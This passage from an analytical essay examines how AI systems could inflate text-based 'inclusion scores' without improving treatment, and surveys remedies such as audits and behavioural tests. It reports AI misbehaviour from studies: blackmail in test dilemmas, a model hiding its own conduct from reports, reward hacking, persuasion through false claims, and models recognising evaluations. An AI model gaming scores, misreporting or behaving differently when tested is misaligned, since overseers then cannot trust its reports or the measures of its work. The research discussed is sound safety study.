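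Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect from training models on documents discussing the values the models were meant to have. Two models later given identical training on examples of good behaviour could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

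In Google's accident, the penalty punished the model for reporting its own conduct, so the model could avoid it by staying silent. Claude's training instead gave it reasons for acting well, and Kutasov and colleagues judged the result by what Claude did in situations unlike the training examples. If they had judged it by how well it could discuss ethics, they couldn't have known whether it had learned anything else. They warn that a model might memorize the constitution without adopting its values.

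Even a test of conduct becomes less reliable if developers train a model on situations too similar to those in the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the test's, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

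## How an AI could raise an inclusion score without changing treatment

Kutasov and colleagues could check what Claude did as well as what it wrote, but an inclusion score is based only on text. How much this limitation matters depends on what people use the score for.

A program could use the score to judge past reform movements, classing one as vindicated if later books express more concern for the people it aimed to help. The campaign against the slave trade would probably meet that test. But a program given only diplomatic texts might also wrongly class the Berlin Act of 1885 as a success for the people of the Congo. Such a mistake could mislead people about which movements to imitate.

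An AI could also use the score when it gives advice. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to support a ban on cages for hens. The chatbot could follow present opinion, or it could try to lead opinion by using the score to project how concern will grow and answering as people might in 2100. A misleading score would then affect what people do now.

Finally, developers could reward an AI in training for raising the score. This is the riskiest use, because training would favour whatever raises the score most easily.

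### ProgressGym: progress as closeness to later centuries

The nearest thing anyone has built is probably the system that Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *ProgressGym*. It covers many values besides inclusion, but it also measures moral progress from text alone. It works roughly like this:

1. Collect books, newspapers, laws and other texts written between 1221 and 2022, and sort them by century.
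2. Train copies of the language model Llama 3 on each century's texts, so that each copy stands in for the people of its time. There are two sizes of model for each of nine centuries, 18 in all.
3. Ask each model about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews. One question asks whether a student who missed an assignment should accept the situation or tell the professor about a family tragedy.
4. Turn the answers to about 5,100 questions into 19 numbers, one for each dimension of value, such as honesty, care or loyalty to one's group.
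5. Use cosine similarity to compare an AI's 19 numbers with those of each century.

By this definition, an AI makes progress if its answers are close to those of later centuries. For each century, the program takes the AI's highest similarity to that century or any later one, and adds up the results. If there were only three centuries, an AI with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 to the 19th, 20th and 21st would score 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2. An AI with the same similarities in reverse order would score 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, because its similarity to the 21st century would count all three times.

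This calculation doesn't measure treatment. ProgressGym would give the same 19 numbers to two versions of the 19th century with identical books, even if only one had abolished slavery. Qiu and colleagues define moral progress as improvement in beliefs and practices, but their score covers only the beliefs that a model picks up from texts. It also treats whatever came later as better, so if people's values had deteriorated in some century, it would count that as progress.

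Qiu and colleagues sensibly looked to history because developers usually train models to match people's current preferences, which may include serious moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. If millions of people take advice from those models, the mistakes could become harder to correct, a risk known as value lock-in. Qiu and colleagues wanted AI systems to learn how values change instead. They did not assume which direction was progress, since a list of correct values would contain its authors' blind spots.

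The researchers acknowledge that the texts are almost all in English and that the models reflect historical values only weakly. On some basic moral questions, the models for all nine centuries gave similar answers. When asked about God and the King, the 13th-century model replied that "in many monarchies" people consider the King to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval writer. This may be partly because the researchers used a modern language model, Mistral 7B, to clean the old texts and put them into modern English before training.

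ProgressGym has separate tests for following values and for anticipating them. Qiu and colleagues compared models trained on each century's own values with models trained on a projection of where those values were heading. With one training method, the first group matched later centuries slightly better (31.7 points against 31.3 for the best projection), but with another, the second group did better (29.5 against 23.3). The researchers call these results exploratory, and the results don't settle whether an AI should try to lead opinion.

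A third test simulates an AI and people influencing each other. The simulated people learn from the AI as well as from history, and the score depends on how close *their* answers come to those of later centuries. An AI could therefore score well by changing what the simulated people say. Qiu and colleagues used the score only to compare methods. They mention that it could also be used to reward an AI, but warn that the AI might over-optimize "a single, flawed metric of progress" and suggest combining several metrics.

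More recent work on lock-in has tried to model the influence of AI on values in more detail. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero simulate people who each have a personal assistant. The assistant keeps a model of its user's values, and its influence pulls the user towards that model:

change in the user's values = α × (assistant's model − user's values)

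Suppose a user has moved from 0.4 to 0.6 on some scale of concern, but the assistant's estimate of her is still at 0.4. If α is 0.5, the assistant pulls her back by 0.1. An assistant that influences people strongly but learns slowly can therefore hold them to their old values after conditions have changed. The user may not notice, because she trusts an assistant that agrees with her.

Unlike ProgressGym, this simulation models both values and how well they suit the social conditions of the time, which is a step towards an outside check. But it measures how well people do given the values they hold. Pigs have no assistants in the simulation, so it provides little evidence of how those values affect them.

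### A worked example: 100 units of effort

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI has 100 units of effort to use on behalf of prisoners. It can produce kinder text about them, which takes 1 unit for each point added to the inclusion score, or it can improve how prisons treat them, which takes 10 units for each point of treatment. Better treatment also leads people to write more kindly, so each point of treatment adds 2 points to the score.

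| How the AI spends its effort | Points of treatment | Inclusion score |
|---|---|---|
| All on words | 0 | 100 |
| Half on each | 5 | 50 + 10 = 60 |
| All on treatment | 10 | 20 |

The plan with the highest score does nothing for prisoners, because a unit of effort adds 1 point to the score if the AI spends it on words and only 0.2 points if it spends it on treatment. The plan that helps prisoners most therefore has the lowest score.

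Now suppose the score had an excellent historical record. In past decades, human reformers always divided their effort equally between words and treatment.

| Decade | Reformers' total effort | Points of treatment | Inclusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 1 | 12 |
| Second | 40 | 2 | 24 |
| Third | 80 | 4 | 48 |

In every decade, the score is exactly 12 times the treatment level, giving a correlation of 1. When the AI raises the score to 100, treatment doesn't improve at all, although a researcher relying on that correlation would reasonably infer an improvement of about 8.3 points. The correlation existed because reformers changed language and treatment together. It doesn't affect the resources each change requires, and only those determine how the AI can get the highest score.

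The result depends on the invented costs. Kind words might become harder to add once every book is full of them, and treatment becomes the cheaper way to raise the score once an extra point from words costs more than 5 units. The AI would also choose treatment if each point of treatment added more than 10 points to the score. For any real score, the result therefore depends on how much it costs to produce the words without changing treatment. Language models have made text very cheap to produce, while the cost of running a decent prison has hardly changed.

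*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar cases, in which training pushed language models towards superficial features, such as length or politeness, because these were easier to produce than better answers. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites a formal model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which an AI whose goal omits part of what people want can cause a catastrophe once it uses resources as efficiently as possible. The prison example is a mild version of this. If the AI took over a budget that reformers used to divide equally, prisoners would miss out on the 5 points of treatment they would otherwise have gained.

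### Four ways the score can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal. All four can affect an inclusion score.

**Regressional.** A high score partly reflects luck or error. Imagine a program that ranks hundreds of past reform movements by how much the score for their group rose afterwards, and picks the top ten. Some will be there because treatment and concern really improved, and others because a word such as "help" changed its meaning. If the true gains and the errors both follow bell curves around zero, the best estimate is:

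expected gain = measured gain × variance of true gains / (variance of true gains + variance of errors)

If the two variances are equal, the true gain averages half of what the score shows. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the easiest kind of failure to beat, because you can discount high scores this way. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no imperfect measure can avoid it. But picking movements by a noisy score still works better than picking at random, so this is a fairly mild problem for someone who only wants to judge the past.

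A relationship that holds for ordinary values may break down at extreme ones, which is called an extremal failure. The score for English books took 160 years to rise by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, but an AI might raise the score for "pig" by 3 standard deviations in a year. Even if small rises accompanied better treatment in the past, nobody has seen a society whose books score that high. A chatbot's projection of a trend a century ahead could fail for a similar reason.

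**Causal.** Someone can change the measure without affecting what used to cause it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises her students' grades, which doesn't teach them anything. In the past, a campaign for prisoners might have produced both sympathetic novels and better prisons. If an AI writes the novels, their number rises without any campaign to improve prisons.

In the adversarial case, other people respond to the measure for their own reasons. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) retells a story from Hanoi under French rule, where officials paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. If a supermarket used an inclusion score to choose its pork supplier, producers would have a similar reason to use inclusive language without improving their pigs' welfare.

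In the first two cases, someone can go wrong just by choosing among things that already exist. The other two require someone to act on the score or respond to it, so rewarding an AI for a high score is more dangerous than using the same score to study history.

### Filling the record with AI-written text

An AI could raise a score most directly by writing some of the text that goes into it. Suppose a score averages over passages about prisoners, and people's passages average 0.3 while an AI's average 0.9. If the AI comes to write 40% of the passages, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, although no person has changed their mind or written anything different. The new text can have this effect even if nobody reads it, because Google Books gives a book the same weight however many people read it.

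AI can raise an inclusion score without anyone planning it. Developers train chatbots to be polite about vulnerable groups, and people use chatbots to write emails, reports and books. A researcher who computes an inclusion score for the 2020s will therefore partly measure how companies trained their models. She could exclude AI-written text if she could identify it, but much of it is mixed with people's own writing.

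AI text may also change how people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them back, and later train on text they have influenced. It reports that the variety of concepts in people's messages to chatbots dropped suddenly and lastingly after new GPT versions were released. The drops are consistent with this loop, but a new version might also attract different users or change what people ask for.

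### Persuading people to speak differently

An AI could also raise the score by changing what people say, and AI systems have been very persuasive in experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems raised agreement by about 14 percentage points more than a chat about something unrelated did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by about 8 points, even though they had helped choose the issues and had spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

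The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can provide. When limited to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An AI rewarded for getting people to speak kindly about prisoners could therefore do this by making false claims about prisons, including that they are already humane.

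However, persuasion by an AI can also change what people do, not only what they say. In another experiment in the same study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The best way to change what people say may not be the best way to change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured people's support for a petition and whether they signed it. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, the effects on support and on signing were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.05). In a second experiment with eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures.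 It raised signing by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for a strategy that combined all the others. An AI rewarded for what people say would tend to learn the informative strategy, and so get fewer signatures.

The signatures it got would still be a gain, so in this case optimizing for words wasted an opportunity but didn't make things worse. The comparison is also rough because it covers only eight strategies. Signing a petition takes a minute, so the experiment can't show whether an AI could persuade people to pay more for chicken for years.

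When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from about 13 points to 2. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after four and a half months. An AI that raised an inclusion score by persuading people would probably have to keep persuading them to keep the score high.

Covert persuasion in everyday use also seems much weaker than these experiments suggest. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, but people outside experiments can decline such a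 conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence that AI persuasion works in the real world on anything like the scale the experiments suggest.

For now, adding text to the written record would probably be easier for an AI than changing millions of minds. A small effect on people's views could still matter if it reached enough of them, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

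### Renaming practices and choosing easy causes

An AI could raise an inclusion score by advising an institution to change its vocabulary. Suppose a prison renames its solitary confinement wing the "care unit". Every report on who is held there now puts "prisoner" near "care", even though the cells and the hours of isolation are the same. The prison could also call neglect an "unmet need", which removes a word that signals indifference.

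Removing negative words can do more harm than adding positive ones. Exposés of neglect can lower the score, as in the pig example, so an AI rewarded for raising the score would have a reason to discourage them or to omit neglect from inspection summaries. Training can make a model leave out bad news without anyone intending it, as in Google's accident with Gemini 4 Argon. If exposés lead to better farms, suppressing them leaves animals worse off than if nobody had used the score.

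An AI that recommends causes could also favour those that are easy to endorse. A company can announce an awareness day for chicken welfare within a week, but switching to slower-growing breeds costs money for as long as it sells chicken. If both produce similar articles, an AI judged by the score would recommend the awareness day. The AI could also choose to help animals that few people object to helping. For example, encouraging people to write more fondly about dogs would raise the average score for animals with hardly any opposition.

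### Institutions that write for the scorer

If a score affects money or reputation, institutions will adapt to it whether or not an AI encourages them. Companies already edit their annual reports to suit the software that analyzes them, and language models make this easier. A company can ask a model for 50 versions of a paragraph about its staff, run each through the scoring program and publish the one with the highest score. It doesn't have to lie, because the program compares only wording, and several honest paragraphs may get very different scores.

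Keeping the word list secret would help for a while, but a company that sees its score every year can work out which changes raised it, and a language model could do this faster. A better scoring program would also leave companies with an incentive to raise their scores without changing treatment. Wang and colleagues describe how models and the systems that evaluate them can adapt to each other during training in ways that preserve shared blind spots. Something similar could happen if companies used one language model to write their reports and rating agencies used a similar one to score them.

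### Would a lightly used score do much harm?

Supporters of an inclusion score might reply that an AI doesn't have to optimize it this hard, and could give it a little weight while relying mostly on other things.

Research on reward over-optimization partly supports them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one AI system to stand in for human judgment and trained other systems to imitate its ratings. They then optimized a language model against the imitations. At first the true rating rose along with the imitation's rating, but then it peaked and fell. When they optimized by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest rating, the true rating followed a simple curve:

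true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is how far optimization has moved the model's answers from where they started, α is how useful the imitation is at first, and β is how quickly its errors reduce that usefulness. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Someone who stopped at 5 would benefit from an imperfect measure. Developers often limit optimization similarly, by penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

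An inclusion score may not produce this early benefit, though. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, moderate optimization found answers that really were better. In the prison example, the AI spends even its first unit of effort on words, because from the start they add the most points per unit. Light use still limits the damage. If the AI spent only 5 of its 100 units on raising the score, prisoners would lose at most half a point of treatment, but they would gain nothing from those 5 units.

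Pushing a measure up too hard can be useless or harmful, depending on the kind of errors the measure makes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that if very large gaps between the measure and the goal are common enough, pushing the measure up can work against the goal. Nobody has estimated how common such gaps are for inclusion scores, but they seem likely once people or machines start aiming at the score, because text is so easy to produce.

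Combining the inclusion score with other measures also helps less than it seems to. Suppose the AI in the prison example maximizes a weighted average of the inclusion score and a perfect measure of treatment. The table shows how much each unit of effort adds to the average.

| Weight on the inclusion score | Unit spent on words | Unit spent on treatment | What the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.105 | Treatment |
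| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 | Treatment |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.12 | Words |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.15 | Words |

The AI switches from improving treatment to changing words once the weight on the inclusion score exceeds one-ninth, or about 11%. Even with four-fifths of the weight on a perfect measure of treatment, the AI will do nothing for prisoners. The exact threshold depends on the invented costs and the scales of the two measures, but the cheaper it is to change words, the less weight can safely be put on the inclusion score.

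This example also assumes that the rest of the weight is on measures of treatment. If it is instead on a dictionary count, a word embedding and a language model that reads company reports, the same easily written paragraph could raise the score on all three.

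## Checking words against treatment

The simplest check on an inclusion score is to put a measure of treatment next to it and investigate when the two move apart.

### Pairing words with outcomes

Researchers have tried this with climate promises, because many companies publish their emissions as well as their intentions. Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri (2026), in *Measuring climate credibility?*, studied an Emissions-to-Talk Index for public companies:

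index = this year's growth in emissions / frequency of climate language in last year's earnings calls

(Earnings calls are meetings where executives discuss results with investors.) A high value means that emissions grew a lot relative to how much executives had talked about the climate. But suppose two companies' emissions both grow by 10%, and one uses 2 climate phrases per thousand while the other uses 10. The first scores 5 and the second scores 1, so the company with the wider gap between words and conduct looks better. A company with rising emissions could improve its score just by talking more. Chortareas and colleagues also tried sorting companies into categories, such as "much talk and rising emissions", which avoids this problem.

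They treat a mismatch between a company's climate language and its emissions as a reason to look further, not as proof of a broken promise. A count of climate phrases doesn't show whether the company promised anything. Emissions can also rise because the company is growing, even if it pollutes less per product, or fall because it sold a factory that the new owner runs exactly as before.

A gap between sympathetic language about prisoners and the number of deaths in custody would need the same careful interpretation. Officials may be insincere, or journalists may have started writing sympathetically because more prisoners were dying. Better record-keeping might also explain the gap, as Fariss argued about human rights reports.

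### Weighting promises by what they cost

Another remedy is to give more weight to words that have consequences for the speaker. A company gives up nothing by saying that chickens deserve respect. But it risks embarrassment if it sets a target with a date and misses it, it commits money when it sets a budget, and others can take it to court if it breaches an enforceable duty.

In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find climate commitments in large companies' annual reports, and calculated the share that were not specific. Between 2017 and 2020, companies with a higher share of vague commitments increased their total emissions more. The researchers found no such link over the whole period from 2010 to 2020, so vagueness is a useful but unreliable clue.

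Share prices provide a more direct measure of cost. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 2,417 announcements and found that the company's shares fell by about 0.24% on average over five days, relative to the change predicted from the wider market. The fall was larger for companies with more credible disclosures, such as emissions data checked by outsiders. Companies with larger falls later cut their emissions intensity more. Investors apparently expected those companies to spend money on keeping their promises. Many other things can move a share price by a quarter of a percent, so one company's price change is weak evidence about its promise.

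Once a scorer rewards specific language, companies can easily supply it, for example by having a language model add "by 2035" to every promise in a report. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) found that 77.6% of the firms it studied already gave specific, verifiable climate disclosures.

A company risks little by setting a date for a target if nobody checks the result. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020. Of these, 633 met the target, 88 missed it, and 320 stopped mentioning it without reporting the result. Finnair was one of the companies that stopped mentioning their target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By 2020 the airline had set new goals for 2025 and 2045 instead.

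Companies' environmental ratings rose when they announced these targets but did not detectably fall when the companies missed them. The press covered only three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had admitted failing, so companies that kept quiet avoided coverage.

A scorer could fix part of this by giving credit only after the deadline and counting a vanished target as missed. That would be unfair to the companies that replaced their target with a more ambitious one. But among companies whose vanished target was for an absolute cut in emissions, 63% would have missed it.

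### A worked example: four years of prison reform

Suppose a foundation pays for a campaign that encourages officials to speak more humanely about prisoners. After four years, it has to decide whether to renew the grant. It has three sets of figures, all made up for this example. The cost-weighted score gives 1 point for each dated target, 5 for each funded project, 10 for each duty that prisoners can enforce in court, and nothing for other statements.

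| Series | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Decision it would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic sentences in official reports | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Renew the grant |
| Cost-weighted score | 30 | 30 | 20 | 45 | Wait a year |
| Average hours out of cell per day | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | End the grant |

In year 3, parliament repealed a duty to let prisoners out for six hours a day, and the cost-weighted score fell by 10. The plain count kept rising because ministers kept expressing sympathy. In year 4, parliament restored the duty, and ministers funded two more projects and set five more dated targets. These changes have had little time to affect prisons, so the cost-weighted score supports waiting.

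The foundation should probably wait too, but first find out why prisoners lost an hour a day. If prisons were short of guards, more humane language wouldn't have helped, and the money might do more good in a campaign for recruitment. If governors simply began recording the hours honestly, treatment may not have changed.

The weights are also open to gaming. Ministers could make up for the repeal of one enforceable duty by announcing ten dated targets.

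### Paying for truthful forecasts

Some payments make it best for people to report what they really believe. Suppose a regulator asks an egg company how likely it is to be cage-free by 2030, and later charges it a penalty:

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the company succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. If the company privately thinks its chance is 60% and says so, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it claims 90%, the expected penalty rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. A forecast that differs from the company's belief adds (forecast − belief)² to the expected penalty, so an honest forecast always has the lowest expected penalty. Researchers call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule can lose this property when the forecaster dislikes risk.

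It also loses the property when the forecast wins the company something else. Suppose a supermarket gives contracts to any producer that forecasts at least 60%. A producer that believes its chance is 50% will claim 60%, because the lie adds only 0.01 to its expected penalty. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that the buyer can allow for this. If a contract is worth 0.09 on the same scale as the penalty, a producer that believes its chance is 60% will claim up to 90%, since (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, so the supermarket can set the bar at 90%. Producers above 60% will clear it, many of them by exaggerating, and producers below 60% won't try, because the added penalty would outweigh the contract. If a contract is worth more than 0.16, no bar works, because the penalty for claiming even 100% is too small to deter every producer below 60%.

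Scoring rules need an outcome that someone can check later. An inspector can count cages in 2030, but nobody can observe then how much a company cared about hens in 2026. A company could game that count by selling its caged farms.

### Tests that look like ordinary life

An employer who wants to do well in an audit study has to treat every applicant fairly, because any of them could be fictitious. Preparing for the test therefore improves treatment, but only at the step researchers test, usually the callback.

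Unannounced checks also keep auditors honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had an independent agency repeat some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

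When plants chose and paid their own auditors, the share of readings within the legal limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in repeat measurements. The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, and the plants then polluted less. Most of the reforms were introduced together, so it's hard to say how much the surprise visits achieved by themselves.

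### Testing what AI systems do

Several recent proposals would judge AI systems by conduct. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, gave models tasks in which two values conflict and scored the steps they took with tools. The same model often showed different priorities in these tasks than in multiple-choice questions about the same conflicts. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that a record of results is not enough. They describe two negotiators who win the same discount, one by listening and the other by making threats. To tell such agents apart, researchers have to watch how they act and how their behavior changes with the situation.

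But language models are getting better at recognizing tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

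A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. Still, the next model could show such a gap.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method for making tests much harder for models to recognize. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has a new model write another. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests. But OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method also relies on private conversations, so outsiders can't fully repeat the check. And a company that tests its own model has some of the same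 conflict of interest as a plant that pays its own auditor.

### Keeping a measure for audit only

Developers can keep one measure out of training and use it only to check the result. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that if training raises the wrong score, the usual progress charts still look good, and no one can see the failure until someone runs a separate evaluation.

The separate measure must not share the weaknesses of the first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal questions and rewarded superficial features of its answers. A second score was supposed to warn them if the model relied too heavily on such features. This score varied widely between answers before training. Afterwards it was close to 0.99 for nearly all of them, and almost all the answers were wrong. For an AI trained to raise an embedding score, prison inspectors' records would therefore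 be a better check than a dictionary count.

An audit also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a bad system 10% of the time, and a developer whose system fails keeps adjusting it and trying again. If each attempt is independent, the chance that a bad system passes at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The developer never trained on the audit, but used it as a criterion by repeating it until the system passed. Wang and colleagues warn of this kind of problem with measures that developers use to decide when to stop training.

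### Limiting how hard a system pursues a score

Limits on optimization can prevent the worst outcomes even when the score is flawed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows in a formal model that a sufficiently capable AI will cause a catastrophe if it maximizes an imperfect reward, unless people specify the reward in an astronomical amount of detail. In the same model, some imperfect rewards lead to better results than the present if people constrain the AI's capabilities enough, but an inclusion score may not be one of them.

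A limit restricts only the quantity it applies to. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares several limits, including caps on how far training can change a model's behaviour and on how much of the model's instructions an optimizer can edit. A short edit to the instructions can have a large effect. Likewise, an AI that may rewrite only 1% of a company's annual report could choose the sentences that most affect the score. The company could also get around the 1% limit by running the AI a hundred times.

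Developers can't choose a safe stopping point by watching the score. They need protected evidence of quality, so a limit works best with an audit.

### The faults of treatment measures

Most of these remedies depend on a good measure of treatment, but the available measures are often poor. Some come from the organisation under scrutiny, as in Gujarat or in the Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare. Others are too narrow, as when a company counts cages but not broken bones.

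An organisation can also report whichever figure makes it look better. For example, a farm might have 10,000 hens, of which 500 die each year, and then expand to 30,000, of which 1,200 die each year. The farmer can truthfully say the death rate fell from 5% to 4%, and a critic can truthfully say deaths more than doubled. Which figure matters more depends on whether it is worse for more animals to live and die this way, which data cannot settle.

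An inclusion score depends on researchers' judgments, even though it seems only to count what people wrote. Leach and colleagues, for example, had to decide which 84 beings and parts of nature to score and which words expressed concern. Such judgments are harder to overlook in a treatment measure, because someone has to say which harms count.

Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, asked ten AI models to book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Nine models did significantly worse, and the best, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of the time. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places, the models' avoidance rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

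The researchers deliberately made the harmful outing the best match for each request, so the low scores don't prove that the models ignore animals. A human travel agent might have booked the same trips. The researchers also decided what counted as harmful, and they included camel rides and horse-drawn carriages, which some people would defend. Every scenario involved mammals or birds, so a model could get a perfect score and still book fishing trips.

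### Asking those affected

Testimony can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. A prisoner might tell an inspector that his five hours "out of cell" consist of standing in a corridor. But a governor can choose which prisoners the inspector meets, and prisoners may fear punishment for complaining. People also don't notice everything that happens to them. When OpenAI used AI systems to look for its models' mistakes in conversations, the systems found some that users had complained about, some suggested only by a change in the user's tone, and some that users seemed not to have noticed.

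Farmed animals can't describe how they are treated, but researchers can learn something from what they do. For example, a researcher could make the door to a nest heavier each day and record when a hen stops pushing it. Cherep and colleagues warn, based on the history of research on animals, that an animal may have an ability even if a test fails to detect it. A fish that does badly in a test designed for hens may need a different test.

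Researchers can't yet observe how future people behave. Economists can estimate how much carbon or debt future people will inherit, but have to assume how many there will be and what they will need. Researchers could check whether executors carried out the wills of the dead, but whether ignoring a wish can harm someone who no longer exists is a philosophical question. Advocates can speak for any of these groups, but the beings they represent can't correct them.

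How people write about animals may affect how AI systems treat them. Brazilek and colleagues found that models avoided harmful outings more often when a larger share of public discussion of the activity was about animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). They avoided the harmful option 83% of the time when it was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but only 1% of the time when it was visiting a marine park in Orlando. With 13 scenarios, the correlation could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the models will do least to protect animals whose welfare people rarely discuss.
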